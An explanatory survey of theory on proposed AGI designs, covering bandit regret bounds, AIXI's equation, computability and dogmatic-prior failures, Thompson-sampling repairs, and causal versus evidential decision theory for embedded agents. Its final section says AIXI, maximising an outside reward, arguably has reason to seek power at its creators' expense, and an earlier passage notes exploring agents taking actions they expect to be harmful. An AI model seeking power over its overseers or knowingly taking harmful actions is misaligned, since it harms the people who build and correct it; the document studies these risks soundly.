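# Proposed AGI architectures and what theory can establish about them

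## What an AGI architecture is and what can be proved about one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. Researchers agree on little more than that. _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (Bennett, 2025) compares the main definitions. Some are based on human-level performance across many tasks. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments, and Wang defines it as adaptation with limited resources. Bennett defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

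Proposals for building AGI often describe an architecture, which is a set of parts, such as a memory, a planner and a perception module, and the connections between them. Far fewer include a proof about what the whole system can do.

### Architectures and agents

An architecture is a design that fixes an agent's components, their connections and the kinds of knowledge they hold, but not every algorithm inside them. The idea is old in cognitive science. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, describes the architecture as the fixed structure within which the mind's processing takes place. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) applies the same idea to two long-running designs, in which learning changes what the agent knows but not the modules or the links between them.

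In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) hold that no formal framework yet exists for comparing AGI architectures. They illustrate what an architecture is with a car assembly line. The axle has to go on before the wheels, but the layout of the line is the same whether a worker or a robot then tightens the bolts.

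An agent is a concrete system that implements an architecture and turns observations into actions. Its environment is everything that receives those actions and sends back observations and rewards. Its policy is the rule that maps the history so far to the next action.

Two agents can share an architecture and still behave very differently. For example, suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers. Each pull pays one unit or nothing, and each lever has its own fixed chance of paying, unknown to the agent. The architecture has a table of each lever's number of pulls and average payout, a scorer that turns each row into a number, and a hand that pulls the lever with the higher number. It doesn't specify the scorer's formula. A greedy agent scores a lever by its average payout so far, while a curious agent adds a bonus to that average that shrinks as the lever gets more pulls.

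Suppose the true chances are 0.6 and 0.4, and both agents start by trying each lever once. In 16% of runs (0.4 × 0.4), the better lever pays nothing on that first try and the worse one pays. The greedy agent then never pulls the better lever again, because that lever's average stays at 0 while the worse lever's average always remains above 0. The curious agent does return to the better lever, because its bonus stays large while the bonus on the lever being pulled shrinks. Over 10,000 pulls, the greedy agent loses about 320 units this way, averaged over all runs.

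So the name of an architecture gives limited information about how it works and what its agents can do. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) makes this point about ACT-R and Soar, which both run on if-then rules but use different mechanisms to choose between them. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) notes that many agents show only a subset of the abilities their architecture has on paper, while some have extra ones. For example, Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that Soar itself lacks.

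### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that an agent with given resources reaches a given standard in every environment in a given class. For the lever machine, we can specify the agent, its resources, the standard and the class of environments.

The class is all machines with K levers whose chances of paying stay fixed. (The field calls them multi-armed bandits, after the slang name for a slot machine.) The resource is T pulls. The standard is a ceiling on regret, which is the reward an agent loses, summed over time, compared with the best policy for its environment. Here the best policy is to pull the best lever every time, so

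regret = T × (chance of the best lever) − the expected sum, over all T pulls, of the chance of whichever lever the agent pulls.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) show in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that the best achievable worst-case regret for K arms and T pulls is of order √(KT). With 2 arms and 10,000 pulls, that is about 141 units in total, or 0.014 units per pull, up to a constant factor.

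The square root comes from the difficulty of telling two similar levers apart. With 10,000 pulls split between two levers, at least one lever gets no more than 5,000. After 5,000 pulls, the average payout of a lever that pays out half the time is still typically off by about 0.007, so the agent has trouble telling a chance of 0.5 from a chance of 0.514. That gap of 0.014 is √(K/T). An agent that cannot reliably detect it may spend a good part of the run on the wrong lever, and a gap of 0.014 per pull over 10,000 pulls again comes to 141.

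That argument sets a floor on the regret of every possible agent. The curious agent gets near this floor when given the right bonus, which shows that the floor is about right. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) compares two choices of bonus. The UCB-1 rule gives a lever with n pulls a bonus of √(2 log T / n), and its regret is of order √(KT log T). The MOSS rule replaces 2 log T with log((T/K)/n) and drops the bonus to zero once the lever has had an equal share of the pulls. At 100 pulls, the bonus is 0.43 under UCB-1 and 0.20 under MOSS, and at 5,000 pulls it is 0.06 under UCB-1 and zero under MOSS. Because MOSS spends fewer pulls exploring levers that are already well tested, it removes the extra factor of √(log T), which is about 3 here.

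Two bounds that match "up to a constant" can be far apart. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a lower bound of √(KT)/20, and *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) proves an upper bound of (K − 1) + 17√(KT) for a version of MOSS. Both are of order √(KT), which is 141 units here, but the lower bound is 7 units and the upper bound is about 2,400, nearly a quarter of the most that any agent could lose.

Sharper results are known for two levers. *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent* (Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan, 2017) reports a theorem of Vogel's that puts the worst-case regret of the best strategy between 0.612 and 0.752 times √(T/4). For 10,000 pulls, this is between 31 and 38 units, though these figures are approximate because the theorem holds in the limit of long runs. The upper figure comes from a simple strategy that alternates between the levers until their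 total payouts differ by about 29 units, then stays with the one that has paid more.

Turned around, the same mathematics gives a sample complexity, the amount of data a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. *No-Regret M♮-Concave Function Maximization* (2024) uses MOSS to pick a single lever after T pulls, and the chosen lever then falls short of the best one by order √(K/T) on average. For an average shortfall of 0.01 with two levers, that means about 20,000 pulls. With the constant in the paper's own proof, which is 40, it means 32 million. (To get from an average to a stated probability takes more pulls still.)

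### Changing the sentence

Each part of a guarantee carries weight, and a small change to any of them can make the result worthless or much stronger.

A regret guarantee depends on the class of environments it covers. If the class contains only one known machine, an agent with the right lever wired in has zero regret without having learned anything. Once the class also includes environments with irreversible mistakes, the guarantee no longer holds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps to it, while a single use of *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, *a* and *b* are swapped. No architecture can avoid the problem, because any first action leads to the zero-reward state in one of the two worlds. Even an agent that tosses a coin loses about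 5,000 of 10,000 units of reward on average.

Kosoy bounds the agent's regret by adding an advisor to whom it may hand over decisions. The result relies heavily on the advisor, who is assumed never to walk into a trap and to have at least a small chance of picking the best action. If the agent cares about roughly the next H steps, its regret is of order H^(3/4) and it asks for help of order H^(1/4) times. At H = 10,000 these are 1,000 and 10, not counting factors that grow quickly with the number of worlds the agent has to tell apart.

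A common way to avoid the trap problem is to compare the agent, in each stretch of time, with the best it could have done from the situation it was already in. An agent that has ruined itself can score well on that measure, and Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for it eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If that chance is 0.9999, the shortfalls over 10,000 steps add up to only one unit, which would be an excellent result on the lever machine. Multiplied together, though, the chances give the agent only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The paper's goal is therefore for total regret to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer, whereas the usual goal is only for regret to grow more slowly than time.

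A guarantee can cover the average over possible worlds instead of every world. For example, Kosoy's main theorem bounds the average regret over a finite list of N worlds. The bound it implies for each world is larger by another factor of N.

### Four questions, four tools

Computability theory studies whether any program can do a task, regardless of how much time and memory it needs. A quantity is computable if some program that always halts can work it out. The length of the shortest program that prints a given text, called the text's Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable. A program can still approximate it by running candidate programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the text so far. This estimate changes only finitely many times and ends up correct, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached its final value. Quantities that can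 be approximated in this way are called limit computable.

*How much computation does it take?* Complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory or circuit depth needed to solve them. A planner that checks every sequence of 50 two-way choices, at a billion sequences a second, finishes in 13 days. For 100 choices, it needs 40 trillion years. The problem is also severe for the lever machine. Kolnogorov and colleagues cite a result that computing the exactly optimal worst-case strategy is virtually impossible beyond four pulls, so people use strategies that are nearly as good.

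Learning theory studies *how much experience* an agent needs to learn, usually in terms of regret and sample complexity. Unlimited computing power would not remove the lower bound in the two-lever example, because the agent lacks data.

Decision theory studies which choice a rule recommends, given an agent's beliefs and goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 0.4 units and a gamble that pays 1 unit in nine out of ten possible worlds and nothing in the tenth. A rule that maximises the average payoff recommends the gamble, while a rule that maximises the worst-case payoff recommends the sure 0.4. Both calculations are correct, so more computing would not resolve the disagreement.

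The disagreement deepens when the environment reacts to the agent. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi imagine a rigged casino whose owner watches the gambler and sets the payouts in response. Regret compares the gambler's winnings with what one lever would have paid on the recorded sequence of payouts. But if the gambler had stuck to that lever, the owner would have set different payouts, so it is unclear what regret measures here.

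### What an agent can represent, learn and do

Results about AGI designs are easy to over-read, because "the architecture can do X" has at least three meanings.

It may mean that some setting of the architecture's internals does X. De los Riscos and colleagues describe a doctor whose understanding allows only one explanatory model for all diseases. When a new disease turns up with familiar symptoms, this doctor can lower the estimated success rate of a treatment from 80% to 60%, but cannot form the thought that there are two diseases. More patients will not help. A second doctor with the same daily routine, who is able to split one model into two, can get it right. (The two share a workflow and not a whole architecture, because the kinds of knowledge they can hold differ.)

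It may mean that training finds such a setting. This is a stronger claim, and proving the weaker one does not prove it. For example, the greedy lever-puller's table and scorer allow it to play perfectly by pulling the better lever forever, but in at least 16% of runs its learning rule leads it to the worse lever and keeps it there.

It may also mean that the deployed system does X. Bennett insists that behaviour comes from software, hardware and environment together, so claims based on software alone are pointless. That seems too strong, since a regret bound is a claim about software, given stated assumptions about the hardware and environment. But his point holds when those assumptions fail. If somebody swaps the levers after the agent has stopped exploring, it pulls the wrong one, even though nothing was wrong with what it represented or learned.

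### True theorems that miss the built system

A theorem can be correct but have little bearing on a real machine, sometimes because it is about an idealised one. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Working approximations exist, as Bennett notes, but each needs its own proof because it may lack the properties proved for AIXI.

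A guarantee can also fail to apply because its assumptions don't hold. UCB-1's guarantee holds when each lever's payouts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that on certain fixed sequences of payouts, the same family of rules can have regret that grows in proportion to time, which is as bad as not learning at all. Other strategies can handle arbitrary sequences, but their regret is still relative to the best single lever, which may earn very little if the payouts drift enough.

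The remaining problem is that the worst case seldom arises. In Vogel's result, the strategy does worst when the levers' chances of paying out differ by about 0.019, such as 0.509 and 0.491, a difference most people would not care about. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that pulls each lever ten times and then keeps to the better one loses about 8 units in 10,000 pulls. The first twenty payouts fail to favour the right lever only about seven times in a million, so this agent does not need the √(KT) guarantee. But at 0.6 and 0.4, the same agent settles on the wrong lever in about 19% of runs and loses about 370 units on average. Whether the worst-case guarantee is worth having therefore depends on which machines the agent will face, which the theorem does not specify.

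## AIXI: an agent specified completely and impossible to run

A single equation determines every action AIXI takes, whereas an architecture usually leaves some of an agent's algorithms open. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 to answer how an agent should act if it had unlimited computing power. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not settle how to drive a car, because nobody has stated precisely what problem a driver has to solve. He offers AIXI as a precise statement of the general problem, together with its solution.

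### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses about the world are programs. To weigh them, imagine a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a written program. A particular 10-bit program comes up with a chance of about one in a thousand, and a particular 20-bit program with a chance of about one in a million. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

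ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Simple patterns get most of the weight, and every computable pattern gets some.

AIXI's learning rule is simple. When an observation arrives, AIXI drops the programs that predicted something else and keeps the relative weights of the rest unchanged. This is Bayes' rule for programs that make definite predictions.

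A simple example is a world with only three candidate programs, of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing by the total of 13/32 gives 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The agent chooses once, left or right, and a lamp may or may not be on.

| Program | Weight | Lamp | Left pays | Right pays | Weight after seeing the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 8/13 | off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
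| 3 bits | 4/13 | on | 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 5 bits | 1/13 | on | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |

Before it sees the lamp, the agent values going left at 9/13, or 0.69, and going right at 4/13, or 0.31, so it goes left. If it sees that the lamp is on, this rules out the 2-bit program. Going right is now worth 0.8 and going left 0.2, so the agent goes right.

The agent can also calculate the value of looking at the lamp before it looks. If the lamp is off (chance 8/13), it would go left and collect 1. If the lamp is on (chance 5/13), it would go right and collect 0.8 on average. Its expected reward with a look is therefore 12/13, or about 0.92, compared with 0.69 without one, so it should give up as much as 0.23 units to look. AIXI explores only when, given its beliefs, it expects the information to increase its reward. It has no separate bonus for curiosity.

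### The equation

In each cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Let m be the last cycle the agent cares about. In slightly modernised notation, Hutter defines AIXI's next action as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over all programs q that would answer the actions a₁ … aₘ with the percepts x₁ … xₘ.

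The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a candidate environment with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). The percepts x₁ … xₘ include those AIXI has already received, so a program that doesn't reproduce them contributes nothing to the sum, which is how AIXI updates on its experience. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until cycle m. Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might do, and each max selects the agent's best reply. The two alternate because the agent will see xₖ before it has to choose its next action. The "arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum. The weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them all by the same factor would not change which action is best.

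Whoever writes down the equation must choose a horizon m and a universal machine. Later papers replace the horizon with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The choice of machine matters because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, though Hutter thought in 2003 that this choice affected the agent only slightly.

### What the theory proves

The strongest results concern prediction alone. Let μ be the true source of a sequence of bits, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Solomonoff's bound adds up, over all time, the expected squared gap between the probability that ξ gives to the next bit and the true probability:

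Σ E[(ξ − μ)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total over an infinite run of predictions is at most 347 plus the constant, so the gap must shrink to zero. Hutter has a similar bound for mistakes. If a predictor that knew the source would make none, the universal predictor makes at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ), which is 1,386 for the same source. Using a different universal machine changes K(μ) by at most a constant, so the choice of machine matters little here.

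Nothing this good is possible for an agent that acts. Hutter's example is in effect a combination lock, where one action out of N gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. With about a million codes, the right one takes about 20 bits to describe. A universal predictor facing a 20-bit source makes at most 28 mistakes, but an agent at the lock may fail about a million times, because each failure rules out only one code, whereas the predictor is shown the right answer after every guess. Hutter also describes a pair of worlds with the same trap as in Kosoy's example, where the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent ruin. No agent can do well in both, because the action that leads to reward in one leads to ruin in the other.

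He therefore looked for weaker properties that AIXI does have. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and strictly better in at least one. Another comes from the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν,

where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that policy π can expect in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, since this weighted average is what its equation maximises. Hutter's 2003 paper went further and said that AIXI could asymptotically learn every problem "of relevance". He presented this as a claim, without a proof.

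### Why AIXI can stop exploring

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward approaches, over time, the best that any agent could still achieve from its situation. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI does not achieve this in all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) recounts this result and attributes it to discounting. An agent that prefers early rewards has to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible, so it never explores enough to correct its prior.

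For example, suppose a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, an untried one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step. Trying the new action once risks losing 0.5 now for a possible gain of 0.5 on that step and every later one, so it is worthwhile if the agent gives the good case a probability above 1/101. Below that, the agent never tries the action, so it gets no evidence and its estimate never changes. If the action always gives 1, the agent loses half the available reward forever.

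Leike and Hutter turn this weakness into a general construction. They take any computable policy π, however bad, and call it the dogma. They then define an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π, a state they call hell. Their new prior gives weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to the ordinary mixture. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a legitimate universal prior.

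With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of hell. While the agent obeys the dogma, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. Only disobeying could tell the hypotheses apart, and AIXI values any disobedience at no more than 0.0099. It therefore follows the dogma as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. On a bit-prediction task, AIXI will stick with a dogma that gets one bit in three right, earning 0.33 per step, even though coin tosses would earn 0.5. On a lever machine, it can keep pulling the same lever forever if that lever gives some reward.

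Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their universal machines are unnatural, but they know of no good definition of "natural" that would rule them out. They cite a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because the ranking it needed doesn't exist. Requiring the machine to be close to a standard one doesn't help much either. At ε = 0.01, the rigged machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The number of extra bits the standard machine needs to run the rigged machine's programs depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the dogma, and "do nothing" is short.

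The construction doesn't work everywhere. The threat of a later hell doesn't affect the choices of an agent that cares only about the next reward, and AIXI with that horizon does succeed at prediction. Bayesian agents also become optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent, provided that they look further and further ahead over time. But Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, by giving each environment a copy that punishes departures.

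The older optimality results are weakened too. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one that does nothing, is as Pareto optimal among the computable environments as AIXI. For any policy and any rival, there is a history after which the two act differently. Some computable environment produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's action and 0 forever for any other, so the rival does worse there.

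AIXI is guaranteed to maximize the Legg-Hutter score only if both are defined with the same universal Turing machine. Suppose we keep AIXI fixed and change the score's machine to give weight 0.99 to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to permanent reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. If we instead keep the score fixed and change AIXI's machine, we can bring AIXI's score as close as we like to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine.

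### A repair by random sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, keep AIXI's beliefs and change how the agent acts on them. Their agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that environment were the true one. It does this for an effective horizon, a period long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted reward, and then draws again.

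In the example with the untried action, suppose the agent gives the good case a probability of 1/1,000. AIXI never tests that case, but the sampling agent draws it about once in a thousand stretches and tries the action, and if the good case is true, the agent finds out. Sampling also frees the agent from a dogma, because the true environment always keeps some probability and the agent eventually acts on it.

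Leike and colleagues prove that in every environment of a countable class, such as all the computable ones, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. They also prove that average regret per step goes to zero, but this result requires a well-behaved discount and a recoverable environment. An environment is recoverable if an agent that switches late to the best policy can still get most of the value, with a loss that shrinks over time. They give no rate of convergence for either result and think one is probably impossible for a class this large.

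Random sampling can lose a lot of reward in the meantime. In one of their examples, there are n + 1 levers. The first gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown lever among the rest gives exactly 1, and the others give nothing. The sampling agent tries about n/2 levers before it finds the best one. With n = 1,000 and a first lever that gives 0.999, it loses about 500 units of reward over 1,000 pulls. An agent that maximises expected reward stays on the first lever and loses 1 unit.

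Traps are a more serious problem. An agent that has already ruined itself can still count as asymptotically optimal, just as it can meet the standard that Kosoy criticises. As Leike and colleagues point out, asymptotic optimality also requires the agent to explore every trap, in case it contains a high reward. BayesExp, an earlier repair by Tor Lattimore that adds bursts of deliberate exploration, has the same defect and must take actions that by its own estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. For an agent that might do real damage, exploring too little, as AIXI does, could well be less of a problem.

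### How far from computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine is used to define AIXI. Suppose some program could. A computable environment could then run the same program and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acts as the program predicts, and 1 forever after the agent first deviates. AIXI would learn that its usual behaviour brings no reward. But this environment is one of AIXI's own hypotheses, with some fixed weight w, so AIXI would expect a reward of at least w from deviating. Once the expected reward for not deviating fell below w, AIXI would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

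A quantity can be uncomputable and still be limit computable, as Kolmogorov complexity is. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI as Hutter first defined it isn't even that, for two reasons. When two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but no program can in general confirm that they are equal, because a difference might still turn up in a later digit. The other reason is that the original definition, for an infinite horizon, counts only rewards in futures that never end, and no finite computation can confirm that a future never ends. (This also makes the agent behave oddly. Offered 1 unit followed by the end of the world, or 0.01 units and an endless future with no further reward, an agent that follows the definition takes the 0.01.)

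Both obstacles disappear if the definition counts every reward and the agent accepts an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Leike and Hutter prove that this version is limit computable for every universal machine. They prove the negative result only for particular universal machines, though their summary suggests a broader result. A companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), reports that the normalised form of Solomonoff's prior is also limit computable.

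Limit computability helps an agent only a little, because the agent cannot wait for the final answer. It has to act on its current guess, with no bound on how bad that guess is.

A computable agent can get as close to AIXI's Legg-Hutter score as we like, but Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps. With a 1% discount per step, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight. Even if the environment could send only one of two percepts at each step, a table covering those steps would need about 10^138 entries, and somebody would have to know AIXI's actions to fill it in.

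### Versions with a budget

Hutter also designed a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Before it starts, it searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program never overestimates its future reward. It excludes any program without such a proof, however good the program is. In each cycle, every remaining program proposes an action and estimates future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program could determine every action by giving inflated estimates. Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any agent with the same limits, by an ordering that relies on these proofs.

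Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 100, there are about 10^30 programs to run. If each gets a million steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about 40 billion years to choose one action. A 100-bit program is only as long as about twelve characters of text. Each extra bit doubles the computing time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle programs of 110 bits in the same time.

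In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a version that could run, called Monte-Carlo AIXI. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. It samples possible futures instead of computing the full alternation of averages and maxima, and it chooses which actions to try in them using a bonus like the one the curious lever-puller uses. It learned small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker from its own play, and made some progress in a version of Pac-Man that hid most of the maze. Leike and Hutter called such applications impressive, which was fair for 2011. But the agent cannot represent patterns that depend on anything further back than its trees reach, so theorems about all computable environments don't carry over to it.

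Later work, surveyed in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), has mostly moved towards prediction. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" (2002) makes the agent computable by restricting its hypotheses, but it remains impractical. Catt and colleagues showed in 2023 that a predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work, and Grau-Moya and colleagues argued in 2024 that training a large network to predict could in principle approach the universal limit. On this view, training a language model on internet text roughly approximates Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that current methods can achieve a lot, though they say the arguments are incomplete and inconclusive.

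### Is Universal AI "theoretically well understood"?

Genewein and colleagues place AI systems on a continuum from human level through superintelligence to Universal AI, their name for the limit that AIXI defines. They describe this endpoint as "theoretically well understood". The team includes Hutter, Legg and Orseau, who know the negative results from their own work.

The phrase is fair if it means that researchers know what AIXI is and where its guarantees stop. The definition is exact, Solomonoff's bound is a strong theorem about prediction, and researchers have proved how far AIXI lies beyond what a computer can do. Genewein and colleagues also say that AIXI is optimal only in the sense that it has the highest average reward under its own prior, and that it need not do best in any individual environment. Among the shortcomings they list is that AIXI is uncomputable and therefore missing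 from its own hypotheses, which causes problems once the agent is part of the world.

The phrase overstates how well AIXI would behave. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI automatically solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, because useful exploration raises expected reward. This is true according to the agent's own beliefs, which is why it would give up some reward to see the lamp, but under a dogmatic prior the same calculation can keep it from exploring at all. They also note that the choice of universal machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, since one machine can simulate another by adding a program of fixed length, though they allow that the choice may matter in practice. It does stop mattering in the limit for Solomonoff's predictor, but not for AIXI, because a difference of 7 bits can keep the agent on a bad policy for as long as that policy yields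 a little reward.

This weakens the idea that agents lie on a continuum with a single endpoint. Each universal machine has its own AIXI and its own ranking of agents, and an agent near the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of another. An upper bound on what any machine could achieve is only as informative as the prior used to define it.

Genewein and colleagues suggest training a very good predictor and then adding planning. The theory supports the predictor better than the planner, because a language model in training receives the correct next word after every guess, just as Solomonoff's predictor receives the next bit. Once planning is added, the system sees only the results of the actions it chooses, so it can predict those results accurately and stay wrong about what all other actions would do.

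## AIXI's decisions when the agent is part of the world

AIXI computes its actions outside the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can read, predict or damage the computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

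In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call this view dualistic. It is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but wrong for a space probe that must check and repair its own computer, or for a program whose opponent runs the same source code. Such agents are embedded, meaning their computation is part of the environment. Other parts of the environment may therefore hold information about what the agent will do.

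### Two ways to value an action

Everitt and colleagues model the world as having a hidden state s that can influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent assigns a probability P(s) to each hidden state, and a probability P(a | s) that it will take action a in that state. AIXI has no counterpart to P(a | s), because its candidate programs take the agent's actions as input and do not predict them. An action therefore cannot by itself change a program's weight.

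Once actions carry information about the hidden state, "the expected utility of an action" has two meanings:

evidential value of a = Σ(s) P(s | a) · U(s, a)

causal value of a = Σ(s) P(s) · U(s, a),

where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a when the hidden state is s. Evidential decision theory treats the action under consideration as evidence about s. Causal decision theory leaves the belief about s unchanged, on the grounds that the action does not affect s. Each theory recommends the action with the highest value, and they can disagree even when the agent's beliefs are the same.

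### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the opaque box being full.

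| | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Causal value | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

Causal decision theorists reply to the evidential calculation that the money is already in the box or it isn't. If the box is full, taking both gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both gives $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is therefore $1,000 better, however accurate the predictor is. Evidential decision theorists answer that agents who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

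The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because with these prizes the evidential value favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues think that situations with this structure are fairly common, such as when an employer guesses whether an applicant is trustworthy. They also think that predictions about an AI could be much more accurate if the predictor has its source code.

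Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's mixture of environments as explicitly causal. AIXI might still learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem if it tried both choices over many rounds. A program in which taking one box causes a payout of a million would fit that experience about as well as a program that contains a predictor.

Evidential reasoning can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose a parasite lowers its host's utility by 10 units and makes the host fond of cats, while petting a kitten adds 1 unit. Half of all agents have the parasite, and 80% of infected agents pet kittens, compared with 20% of healthy ones. The evidential value of petting is −7 and that of not petting is −2, so an evidential agent refuses. But petting doesn't cause the parasite, so by refusing, the agent only avoids bad news and loses 1 unit of utility. The causal values are −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so a causal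 agent pets the kitten.

### Plans of several steps

When Everitt and colleagues extend the two theories to agents that act repeatedly, evidential decision theory has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent uses its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory has only one version, because a causal agent never counts its own actions as evidence and so learns nothing extra about the present from its later actions.

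The two evidential agents choose differently if they can first pay a doctor 4 units to remove any parasite. An agent that stays at home may later meet a kitten, which both evidential agents would refuse to pet. The policy-evidential agent treats this planned refusal as evidence of good health even before a kitten appears. It values staying at home at −3.5, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent values staying at home at −4.3, so it goes to the doctor.

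In another variant, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it knows the contents, even an evidential agent takes both boxes. An action-evidential agent assigns a value of $501,000 to looking and $990,000 to not looking. It would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid free information, whereas AIXI in the lamp example would pay for information.

Before the predictor acts, a causal agent may also pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The contract makes taking one box the better choice, and the predictor knows this, so the agent values signing at $700,000 and not signing at $501,000. The evidential agents would take one box without the contract, so they would not pay for it.

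Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents get. By that standard, causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem, so neither theory is the final answer. Many philosophers would reject the standard, since they consider taking both boxes rational even though the agent ends up with less money.

### From reward to utility

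AIXI maximises a reward signal from outside, which arguably gives it a reason to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they choose to give it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore let AIXI maximise other utility functions, which assign a number to each entire history of actions and percepts, so that a designer could specify the goal directly.

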